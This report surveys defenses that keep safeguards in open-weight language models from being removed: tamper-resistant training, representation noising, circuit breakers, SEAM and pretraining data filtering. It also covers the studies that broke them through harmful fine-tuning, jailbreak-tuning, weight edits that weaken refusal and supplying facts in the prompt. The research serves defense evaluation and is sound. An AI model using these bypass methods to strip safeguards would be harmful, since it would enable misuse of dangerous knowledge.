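Suppose a model has one weight, θ, now equal to 2. The attacker's training always moves the weight halfway toward 8, so it becomes 5. Let danger be *S*(*w*) = *w*², where *w* is the weight after the attack, and let the loss of general ability be *R*(θ) = (θ − 3)². Both λs are 1. The objective is then 25 + 1 = 26.

To improve θ, the developer needs to know how each loss changes as θ changes. The slope of *S* at the attacked weight is 2 × 5 = 10, and the slope of *R* at the original weight is 2 × (2 − 3) = −2. With a step size of 0.1, the update is

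new θ = 2 − 0.1 × (10 − 2) = 1.2

If the attacker tries again from 1.2, the weight ends up at 4.6. Danger falls from 25 to 21.16, while the loss of general ability rises from 1 to 3.24. The total falls from 26 to 24.4, so the developer accepts the tradeoff.

As a shortcut, this update computes the slope of *S* at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the original ones, as if the attack added a fixed amount. But the attack moves the weight only half of the remaining distance, so changing θ by 1 changes the attacked weight by 0.5, and the true slope of *S* with respect to θ is 5. The shortcut gives 10, which has the correct sign but is twice the true value.

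The shortcut makes the method practical for a real model, because an exact calculation would have to trace the effect of billions of weights through all 64 steps of the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues reduced the computation further by measuring danger at several points along each simulated attack, so that a single run covered attacks of many different lengths. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model on eight graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

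The toy example leaves out the most important fact, that a large model's weights can be set in a huge number of ways. Researchers hope to find a setting from which the attacker's training makes no progress at all, rather than one that only starts the attacker farther from the goal.

### What TAR achieved

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the biology version with 26 kinds of fine-tuning and the chemistry and cybersecurity versions with 24. The attacks used different data and training settings, and most ran for 500 steps. The researchers measured knowledge of the restricted subject with WMDP, the multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 percent. They measured general ability with MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, leaving out the subjects close to the restricted one.

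| | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, original model | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| WMDP, TAR before attack | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| WMDP, TAR after attack (average) | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| WMDP, best earlier method after attack (average) | 61.3% | 44.3% | 41.3% |
| MMLU, original model | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| MMLU, TAR before attack | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

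The initial safeguard made the published model safe, but the nested loops were needed to keep it safe after attacks. With only the initial safeguard, the biology score rose from 27.3 percent before the attacks to 61.6 percent after them. With only the nested loops, it fell from 47.3 percent to 35.5 percent.

TAR substantially reduced general ability, lowering MMLU scores by 10.6 points on average. The model trained to resist attacks in biology lost about 30 percent of its margin over guessing on subjects unrelated to biology. Developers can reduce this loss by giving resistance less weight in training. When Tamirisa and colleagues gave it a quarter of the weight, general ability recovered to 62.5 percent, but the biology score after attack rose to 39.9.

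Ordinary fine-tuning still worked in one test, where training the biology version on economics raised its economics score by 5 points and its WMDP score by only 2. But when TAR blocked an attack, the model's general ability dropped too. Tamirisa and colleagues accepted this for attackers, but noted that an honest user whose data happened to include some restricted material could degrade the model by accident.

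The refusal version was much less effective. After five fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model complied with 63.9 percent of harmful requests on average, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary Llama model. Its conversation quality score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

The averages also obscure some successful attacks. Some of these trained only a small set of added weights, and others used unusual training settings. One kind of attack had broken an earlier version of TAR, so Tamirisa and colleagues added it to the simulated attacks. The biology score after that attack then fell from 58.7 to 29.7 percent. They took this as a sign that developers could fix weaknesses as they found them, but the developer of an open-weight model can't issue a fix after release. The result also suggests that TAR protects best against attacks the developer has thought of.

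### Representation noising and circuit breakers

Other researchers have worked directly on a model's internal activations, or representations.

Rosati and colleagues introduced representation noising (RepNoise) in 2024. They trained a model so that harmful questions and answers produced something close to random noise at every layer, to leave an attacker's fine-tuning with nothing useful to build on. In their tests, the model still refused more than 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples. They acknowledged that more aggressive training settings could break the defense.

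In 2024, Zou and colleagues designed circuit breakers to stop hostile prompts from producing harmful answers. A prompt that disguises a harmful request can get past refusal training. Circuit breakers act on the model's internal processing as it starts to produce a harmful answer. The developer trains the model so that its activations in those cases point in a direction unrelated to their original one (mathematically, at right angles to it). The model then produces incoherent text instead of a useful answer, however the user phrased the request.

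Circuit breakers failed to resist fine-tuning, but they were not trained to withstand an attacker who changes the weights. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with circuit breakers and found that it complied with 84.8 percent of harmful requests, more than the ordinary model did after the same fine-tuning. An older Llama model with RepNoise complied with 74.5 percent. But circuit breakers barely affected conversation quality, and Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which circuit breakers protected against an attack that data filtering alone didn't stop.

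### The same attacks, run again

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the original published RepNoise and TAR models. They chose these two methods because each came with a clear statement of which attacks it should withstand, and they mostly tested the models against those attacks.

Researchers retesting RepNoise first repeated the original attack with the original code, except that they shuffled the training examples, as most people do, and ran the attack five times. In two of the three settings, the worst of the five runs left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one. The original result was real, since it fell within the range of the new ones, but it was favorable by chance.

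TAR had the same problem. Qi and colleagues repeated three attacks that its inventors had reported as failures or partial successes. For each attack, the best of five runs raised the biology score above 60 percent, close to that of the unprotected model.

Other small changes also made a difference:

| What Qi and colleagues changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Used a standard fine-tuning program instead of the inventors' own | Attacks on both defenses became more reliable |
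| Slightly altered the training schedule | An attack on TAR that sometimes failed now worked consistently |
| Put the test questions in the model's normal chat format | The first published TAR model scored over 45% in biology before any attack, not 25% |
| Fine-tuned on harmless data only | Both models recovered much of the behavior or knowledge that the defense had suppressed |

The last row is the most damaging because it contradicts the explanation of why the defenses should work. Training on unrelated text can't restore knowledge that a model no longer contains, so both methods must have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. Qi and colleagues found that TAR probably worked by making the first steps of an attack so unstable that they wrecked the model. An attacker who avoided this instability met little further resistance.

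They also objected to reporting averages, because a real attacker would pick the attack that works. Of the 28 biology attacks in the first version of the TAR paper, 20 were variations on a single approach with the same data. Only two were of a type that reliably broke the defense, so they hardly affected the average.

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted much of this and revised their paper. They found that some of the dangerous material had got into the data they used to preserve general ability, which explained the result with the chat format. A software bug had also caused the test attacks to shuffle their data into orders already used in training. They corrected both problems and retrained the models. The results in the table above come from the revised paper. It claims resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, compared with up to 5,000 in the first version, and shows that results vary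 a good deal by 1,000 steps. Qi and colleagues found that the corrected biology model also refused harmless biology questions.

Qi and colleagues suggest that developers of defenses follow makers of safes, who specify the attack a safe can withstand. One standard rating certifies that a safe will hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with common burglary tools. A buyer knows exactly what the rating covers, though someone may still be able to open the safe. A claim that a model resists fine-tuning is only this precise if the developer specifies the attacker's tools and time.

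### TamperBench

Qi and colleagues examined two defenses closely. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared many more under the same conditions. It tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that each had a published defense. Most of the attacks were kinds of harmful fine-tuning, two used harmless data to imitate an honest user, and one altered the model's internal activations while it ran. For each pair of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result.

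The researchers measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. To score high, an answer must comply with the request and be specific and convincing. The researchers excluded any attack that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10 percent. This rule is important because a badly damaged model may agree to harmful requests without giving useful answers.

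At least one attack pushed each of the 21 models above 0.74. Unprotected models of 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The most effective attack overall was jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with prompts like those people use to get around refusals.

Only two of the five published defenses showed any benefit. TAR lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76, but the protected model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the original. A model that much weaker will give less convincing answers to harmful questions whether or not it resists tampering, so the 0.12 improvement may overstate TAR's protection. CRL, a later development of circuit breakers, kept the model's general ability. It did nothing against deliberate attacks but reduced the harm from innocent fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26.

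Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defenses themselves, to three models each:

| Defense | Average harm after malicious attacks | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | Fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct; no effect on the other two models | Large loss in the inventors' published version |
| CTRL and T-Vaccine | Still 0.70 or more | MMLU-Pro fell from about 0.4 to below 0.1 on the Llama models |
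| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD | Within 0.04 of the unprotected model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | Varied |

This is hardly a ranking. TAR comes out slightly ahead among defenses that leave a usable model, on one model out of three.

Some of these methods were meant only for companies that let customers fine-tune a hosted model and worry about a little harmful data mixed in with a lot of ordinary data. Hossain and colleagues therefore also tried a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2 percent harmful data, and tuned the settings of two defenses against it. For Booster on Qwen3-8B, tuning lowered the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, however, every tuned defense still ended at 0.82 or higher.

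TamperBench tests only whether a model refuses. TAR's best results were in restricting knowledge, so the benchmark doesn't directly contradict them, although Qi and colleagues' tests do. TamperBench also includes few large models. Hossain and colleagues ran a smaller set of attacks on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and the models reached scores of 0.88 and 0.93. Neither model had a special defense, so the results show that size alone doesn't protect a model but leave open whether defenses work on large models.

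### Newer methods

SEAM, which Wang and colleagues published in 2025, returns to the idea of self-destruction. It is meant to make harmful training ruin the model for everything else, rather than to stop an attacker from training it.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) explains that SEAM trains a model until its gradients for harmful and useful tasks point in opposite directions. A gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and fine-tuning moves the weights against it. A fine-tuning step that improves the model at harmful tasks therefore makes it worse at useful ones.

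For a small training step, the change in the useful loss is approximately

−η × (*g*ₕ · *g*ᵤ)

where η is the step size, *g*ₕ and *g*ᵤ are the harmful and useful gradients, and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose a model has two weights, with *g*ₕ = (3, 4) and *g*ᵤ = (−4, −3). The product is −24. With a step size of 0.01, the attacker lowers the harmful loss by about 0.25 and raises the useful loss by about 0.24. After many such steps, the attacker has a model that is willing to help but no longer can.

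Resistance trained into the weights only deters an attacker who has to train the model. Kuo and colleagues applied SEAM and TAR to Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, then attacked them without any training. Their main attack edits the weights to weaken an internal signal associated with refusing. In one set of tests on the 8-billion-parameter model with SEAM, the attack raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 2 to 73 percent. The share reached 85 percent when the same attack was used on the model without SEAM. TAR held up better, with 26 percent of requests succeeding after the attack. On another set of tests, the paper reports both 33 and 77 percent for TAR under what seems to be the same attack, so TAR's advantage is uncertain.

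Those figures count the attack as successful on a request if any of up to 96 variants worked, which makes it look more effective. But ten promising variants picked in advance achieved 85 percent of the full effect on average. Kuo and colleagues also trained models specifically to resist this attack, which cut its success rate by 10 to 20 percent.

The result follows from what Qi and colleagues found. SEAM includes a training term meant to move the model away from harmful answers, but much of the knowledge behind those answers evidently stays in the weights. An attacker who can extract it without fine-tuning never triggers the self-destruction. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes the same criticism of the field in general, arguing that people who run a model themselves can often manipulate its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources than retraining requires.

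Casper and colleagues list more than a dozen other methods from 2025, but note that nobody has compared all the main types thoroughly. They say outside testers have confirmed resistance to at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning, while the methods' inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Better measurement may narrow that gap. *TamperTest* (2026), for example, tracks a model throughout an attack instead of only before and after it, and its tests revealed failures in existing defenses.

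One of the methods that outsiders haven't tested may work better. The independent tests described here only cover defended models of up to about 8 billion parameters. gpt-oss-120b is roughly 15 times that size, and Inkling is more than 100 times that size. No outside test has shown one of these methods protecting a model as large as either against a determined attacker.

### What a higher cost buys

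Researchers who build these defenses reasonably reply that a defense can be useful without stopping every attack. Henderson and colleagues aimed from the start to increase the resources an attacker needs, and Tamirisa and colleagues write that TAR can "eventually be circumvented" and should be one protection among several. Even Qi and colleagues accept that the defenses they broke may make some attacks require more resources.

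The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on a small model cost one research team about $200, or 2 cents a step. At that price, the 500 steps that TAR is said to withstand cost $10. If an attack works only once in five attempts, the attacker needs about $50. Casper and colleagues' estimate, tens of dollars for several thousand steps, is lower still per step.

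If the price of a training step rises in proportion to a model's size, 500 steps on a model 100 times as large would cost about $1,000. This is a rough estimate, because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and nobody has carefully studied how the number of steps needed to overcome a defense changes with model size. A defense could be valuable if it forced attackers to take far more steps on a larger model, but $1,000 would be a small expense for the attacker OpenAI imagined, who has at least a million dollars.

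Training a model with TAR takes 750 rounds of 64 simulated attack steps, or 48,000 steps in total, not counting the updates to the model itself. That is nearly 100 times the length of the attacks TAR is reported to resist. A developer has to do this only once per model, and might consider it worthwhile if it made every attack require more computation.

But if a defense costs $1,000 to break, only one person has to pay that. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, points out that one person can tamper with a model and pass the result to a large number of users, as people already do on Hugging Face.

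Tse and colleagues also note that the largest models are expensive to run as well as to fine-tune, but this barrier exists even without tamper-resistant training.

Defenses that only make safeguards harder to remove are more useful against people who aren't trying very hard. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer records doesn't want to lose the model's refusals and won't look for a way around a defense. CRL reduced this kind of accidental damage without any loss of general ability, and Booster did very well against a small amount of harmful data on one model. Delaying an attacker could also be valuable if it gave others time to prepare for a dangerous new ability, but a delay of several hundred training steps lasts only minutes.

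The measured costs are far too low to stop a capable attacker. Henderson and colleagues' standard was that the attacker should gain nothing by starting from the published model. For gpt-oss-120b, a defense would meet that standard only if it made an attack about as expensive as the original training. A defense could fall well short of that and still matter, but the ones outsiders have tested add between nothing and a few hundred dollars to the cost of an attack, for models of the size tested.

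### Use in released models

No production release is documented as using TAR, RepNoise, SEAM or a similar method. Casper and colleagues found no mention of such training in the language model documents they examined, or for six widely used image and video generators. The models with these defenses are research versions of existing models, mostly Llama, published for others to test.

The closest thing to an exception is Muse Spark Open, whose extra safety training Meta hasn't described.

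## Experiments that filter the pretraining data

A developer can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. TAR, SEAM and similar methods instead start with a model that has already learned such material and try to stop an attacker from using that knowledge.

Removing the model's refusals then wouldn't help an attacker much, because the model wouldn't have the knowledge. The attacker would have to find documents that contain it and train the model on them until it learned the content.

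In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested pretraining data filtering by training language models from scratch with and without documents on dangerous biology. The team came from EleutherAI (a nonprofit research group), UK AISI and the University of Oxford. In a web article about the study, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI argues that suppressing knowledge after training can plausibly work only when people use a model through a service that the developer monitors.

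### The filter and the models

The filter had to use little enough compute to run over hundreds of millions of documents. Its first stage searches each document for terms, such as "pathogen", that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. About 92 percent of the documents contain too few of these terms to raise concern and go straight into the training data.

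In the second stage, a classifier estimates how likely each document in the remaining 8 percent is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The classifier is a small language model that the team trained on about 198,000 labeled documents. A news article about a flu outbreak, for example, might contain several of the listed terms but still pass this stage.

Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, and the classifier used 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model. That share should be smaller for larger models, because the computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the computation needed for training also depends on the size of the model. For a model ten times as large, trained on the same text, the share would be less than 0.1 percent.

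O'Brien and colleagues compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The last stage of training, which covered 50 billion of those tokens, included extra instructional and specialist text. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged, which was 8.4 percent of the main training data and 9.4 percent of the last-stage data. For the "weak filter" model, the team filtered the main data the same way but used the classifier on the last-stage data, removing only 5.0 percent of it. Neither filtered model used the classifier throughout, because the team preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

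The team replaced the removed documents so that all the models trained on the same amount of text. In the last stage for the weak filter, the team used documents that the word search had flagged but the classifier had approved. This kept the share of scientific text about the same.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues used the biology questions in WMDP as a proxy measure of dangerous knowledge. Experts wrote the questions to cover subjects close to biological weapons without giving away anything harmful.

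Always choosing the longest answer on WMDP scores 46 percent, well above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The team therefore made two stricter versions. One left out every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. The other measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the choices together.

On the first version, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than an unfiltered model with circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful. On the second version, the filtered models scored at about chance. The team found no clear loss of general ability in tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 of the 57 academic subjects in MMLU. They excluded the other four subjects, which were closely related to the filtered material.

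This setting favored the filter. The search terms came from documents collected for WMDP, so the filter and the test covered the same topics. A developer worried about real weapons has to decide for itself which knowledge is dangerous, and can't be sure that an attacker will want the same knowledge.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

For the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the WMDP documents twice over, for about 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models learned some of the material but still scored well below the unfiltered model. Earlier defenses had generally failed within a few hundred steps.

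The team also fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The filtered models' scores on dangerous biology didn't change, while the circuit breakers quickly stopped working. This may be the paper's most convincing result, because the same kind of test had shown that RepNoise and TAR left hidden knowledge in models.

Filtering did less well when the team altered the models' internal activations directly. That attack worked well on the multiple-choice questions but failed when the model was given the questions without the answer choices. The team suspects that the attack taught the model tricks for answering multiple-choice questions rather than biology.

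Running 10,000 steps is not a high barrier, since each attack took only 17 hours on two H200 chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think attackers are more likely to be limited by a lack of good training data, and note that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make.

That figure probably overstates the difficulty because it includes the test questions, which experts had to write. The training documents were scientific papers. But an attacker might find dangerous material much harder to collect than a harmless substitute.

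The team also tried to teach the models false biology. It had a language model rewrite the WMDP documents in two versions, one with subtle errors and one with obvious errors, and mixed the results into the last stage of training. This made the models learn slightly more slowly during an attack, but it often raised their scores on dangerous biology before any attack. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

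### Filtering and circuit breakers together

Filtering and circuit breakers fail in different ways, so the team also tested models with both.

| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breakers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on dangerous biology | Best single defense | Weaker | About the same as filtering, or slightly better |
| Example questions and answers in the prompt | Some protection | Better than filtering | Better than either |
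| Altering internal activations | Depends on the test | Depends on the test | Better than either |
| Supplying the relevant text in the prompt | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Fine-tuning and supplying the text | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The fourth row shows the main limit of filtering, which is that a model can still use facts supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write a question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. An expert could answer the questions from memory, but anyone else would need to read the abstract. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well, even though they hadn't learned the facts in training.

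Many people now use models that can search the web, so an attacker may not need to paste anything in. The paper argues in a footnote that this matters less than it seems, since someone with a search tool could find the same information without a model. That argument is reasonable for a chatbot that summarizes a page or two, but much weaker for an agent that can read hundreds of papers, work out which ones apply, and explain them to someone who wouldn't have known what to search for. OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss is evidence for this, because browsing was one of the main reasons the biology scores went up.

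Circuit breakers cover this gap only until the attacker fine-tunes the model. An open-weight developer that used both data filtering and circuit breakers would protect against an attacker who only searches or only fine-tunes, but not against one who does both.

A company that hosts a model can benefit from the same limit. It could train one filtered model and let only vetted scientists connect it to a database of sensitive papers. The developer of a downloadable model cannot control which users connect it to such a database.

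### Anthropic's smaller effect

Anthropic published its own experiment the same month, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They trained pairs of models from scratch on equal amounts of data, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data.

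The researchers first compared six ways to identify harmful documents, ranging from matching a list of names to prompting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude was the most accurate, but running it over all the training data would have cost too much. A much smaller model they fine-tuned for the job was nearly as good.

Chen and colleagues then tried using the small model to flag documents and Claude to double-check them. This should have been more precise, but the model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on dangerous subjects than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that their accuracy test was misleading because it used only documents written by language models, which differ from real web pages. A developer that checks only its classifier, and not the model it trains, could miss a failure like this.

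With the small classifier alone, the score on WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. The researchers describe this as a 33 percent reduction because they measure from the score for guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The filter caused no significant drop in science, coding, prose or general knowledge. Results in mathematics were noisier.

The effect is real but small. The filtered model kept two-thirds of the unfiltered model's accuracy above chance, and the unfiltered model hadn't known much. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that answer more than 80 percent of these questions correctly, as many open-weight models do. Chen and colleagues also left fine-tuning for future work, so their experiment shows that filtering can remove some knowledge but doesn't measure how hard it would be to restore.

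### Filtering single tokens

A document filter keeps or discards whole documents, but a model can learn from a few words in an otherwise harmless one. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from short quotations in English web pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing only the unwanted tokens.

The researchers used models too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they instead tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology. This substitute test is demanding because the two subjects overlap a lot.

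To label individual tokens as medical, the researchers used an interpretability tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, some of which correspond to subjects such as drugs or health. They labeled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to related tokens next to it. For example, they wanted to catch all three words in "insert the catheter". They trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the full training data.

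Rathi and Radford tested two ways of removing medical tokens. In the first, the model still received the tokens as input but was not trained to predict them. In the second, they also replaced the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never received them. The second method removed more medical knowledge.

The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their performance dropped slightly in biology and not noticeably outside biology and medicine. Their written answers were often nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

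The headline result is a "7,000-fold compute slowdown", which compares two amounts of computation:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well

The largest filtered model was about as good at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computation. Both effects grew as the models got larger.

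The 1/7,000 figure is somewhat uncertain because it seems to depend on extending a trend line beyond the data. The researchers increased the training text along with the size of the model, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. Their largest model had about 30 times as many parameters as the smallest, and so used about 900 times the computation. An ordinary model with 1/7,000 of the largest model's computation would be smaller than any they describe.

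To measure how much effort an attack takes, which the slowdown doesn't show, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical text until they caught up with an unfiltered model. They compared filtering with RMU, a method that trains a finished model to produce random-looking activations on unwanted subjects.

| Method, at 1.8 billion parameters | Fine-tuning data needed to catch up, compared with RMU |
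|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 1.5 times as much |
| Not training on medical tokens | 3 times as much |
| Replacing medical tokens | 13 times as much |

These gains are useful, but 13 is far below 7,000. The advantage of document filtering is also much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering beat other defenses by more than a factor of ten. However, one paper measured how long an attack takes to succeed completely, while the other measured how much a model has learned after a fixed amount of training. As the models grew, the attacks also needed less compute relative to pretraining. This decline was slower with filtering than with RMU, so filtering compared better with RMU at larger sizes even though its own protection was weakening.

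Token filtering unexpectedly made refusal training more effective. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model trained on data with replaced tokens refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing many more ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents was poor at distinguishing the two kinds of question. The benefit was unexpected because a model trained without information about a subject might be bad at recognizing questions it should refuse. A developer could therefore combine token filtering with refusal training.

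### OpenAI's result from gpt-oss

All these experiments used research models. Of the developers covered here, only OpenAI has reported how changing the biology data affected a model it released.

OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for weapons-related material on the pretraining data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To measure the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which performs about as well on general science and mathematics tests but was trained without the cut to the biology data. They removed o4-mini's refusals using the same training data as for gpt-oss, so that refusals wouldn't distort the comparison.

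They expected o4-mini to do better in biology. Instead, the biology scores of gpt-oss were about what its general ability would predict.

Wallace and colleagues take this to mean that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". More hopefully, they suggest that an attacker may not gain much by training gpt-oss on additional biology data, since a model trained on about twice as much of it was no better. But they also warn that restoring the documents removed by the filter might make the model more dangerous.

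Both statements can be true if they refer to different documents. The datasets that OpenAI halved may have contained mostly ordinary biology, and gpt-oss still had plenty of that. The filtered documents may have contained information that appeared nowhere else.

### Why the results differ

| Source | Largest model | What was left out | Effect on knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Documents with several listed biology terms | Near chance on the strictest test |
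| Chen and colleagues | Undisclosed | Documents that a classifier judged harmful | One-third less above chance |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion parameters | Medical tokens | Near chance on medical exams |
| Wallace and colleagues | 116.8 billion parameters | Weapons-related documents and about half of several biology datasets | No visible effect from the halving |

The most likely explanation is that halving a dataset removes very few facts. If a fact appears in ten documents and the developer discards half of all documents at random, the chance of losing all ten is 1 in 2¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent. A filter that catches 95 percent of the relevant documents has about a 60 percent chance of catching all ten (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). And if OpenAI halved the datasets by repeating them less often during training, it wouldn't have removed any facts.

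Rathi and Radford found the same pattern when they deliberately added errors to their labels. When the labels had few errors, adding slightly more made filtering much less effective, while further errors mattered less, so a filter has to be very thorough to do much good. They could make up for a poor classifier by filtering more aggressively, but this also removed more useful text.

This explains the halving but not the GPT-4o filters, which were supposed to remove documents completely. The comparison with o4-mini doesn't show whether those filters worked, because Wallace and colleagues don't say whether OpenAI used similar ones on o4-mini's data. Meta's tests for Code World Model suggest that OpenAI's filters left in most of what the WMDP biology questions cover, since gpt-oss-120b answered most of them correctly and did about as well as Llama 4 Maverick. The filters may have targeted more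 dangerous documents, in which case a test made of harmless questions would miss their effect.

Model size could also affect how well filtering works. gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models, and larger models tend to learn more from each example. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether such models need more extensive filtering. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as their models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse once a model can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

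The models also differ in their later training. gpt-oss went through extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks, which may have taught it some biology that the pretraining filter couldn't affect. The *Deep Ignorance* models had no training of this kind, not even to follow instructions. Finally, WMDP mostly tests facts, while several of OpenAI's tests require a model to work out what went wrong in an experiment. A model that reasons well can do better on those without knowing more.

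The academic results are stronger evidence of the effect of filtering, because the researchers trained otherwise similar models with and without a filter, while OpenAI compared two finished models that differed in many ways. But OpenAI's result is a useful warning that a developer can reduce the biology in a production model's training data and see no difference in the scores.

### Facts, habits and skills

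Filtering seems best suited to specific facts. Thinking Machines proposes that developers could separate dangerous knowledge from general intelligence, at least in biology. Much of biology consists of experimental results, such as which conditions or ingredients make a procedure work. A model usually learns these from particular documents and can't easily deduce them. Thinking Machines cites the *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic experiments as early support but calls the idea a hypothesis. It doesn't say that it filtered Inkling's data this way.

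Filtering seems less suited to preventing habits such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into producing it. Meta gave a similar reason for leaving hateful text in Llama 2's data. A model doesn't need rare information to be abusive, so there is no small set of documents to remove. It may also need some abusive text in its training data to recognize abuse.

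Hacking depends partly on specific facts, such as how a known vulnerability works, but much of it is ordinary programming skill. Someone who can find and fix a bug knows most of what they need to exploit it. Casper and colleagues cite offensive hacking and defensive security as an example of abilities that filtering may be unable to separate.

In October 2026, Moonshot AI tried to limit the offensive hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents as its most capable open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company reduced these abilities before publishing the weights. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot removed cybersecurity-related data from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks. The model scored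 81 percent on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a version without these measures.

K3.1 Pro is by far the largest model for which a developer has reported such a comparison, and the effect was modest. The model was still better at hacking than its predecessor, so the filter slowed the growth in hacking ability from one Moonshot model to the next but didn't stop it.

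It also isn't a clean test of pretraining filtering. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model shares a base model with Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If Moonshot left the security material in the original pretraining data, the base model had already learned it. Filtering from the beginning might have a larger effect, but it might also damage the model's programming ability, one of the main reasons people want it.

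### Working out what was removed

Even a perfect filter might not keep dangerous knowledge out of a strong model. People discovered all this information, so a model with enough general scientific knowledge could in principle rederive some of it. Thinking Machines lists this as one of two main uncertainties about its hypothesis. The other is that dangerous and ordinary knowledge may not be distinct enough for a filter to separate.

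A model could work out some kinds of filtered information more easily than others. It might infer a general principle from a textbook, but reasoning alone often can't reveal which of twenty plausible conditions makes an experiment succeed. The model could list all twenty, but an attacker would then need weeks of skilled laboratory work to test them, so filtering would still have slowed the attacker down.

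To keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge that follows from ordinary biology, a developer would have to remove the ordinary biology too. That would make the model less useful to doctors and scientists, who far outnumber attackers. No experiment here measures this tradeoff in a model strong enough to do real scientific work. The *Deep Ignorance* models kept their general ability, but they were weaker than other open-weight models of the same size. The team also stopped training them once the unfiltered version reached 50 percent on WMDP.

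Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would be useful even if a model could reconstruct the missing knowledge, because the model would have to reason about it at length, and a monitor could notice. This argument is good for hosted models, but an attacker can run an open-weight model on their own hardware, where nobody monitors its reasoning.

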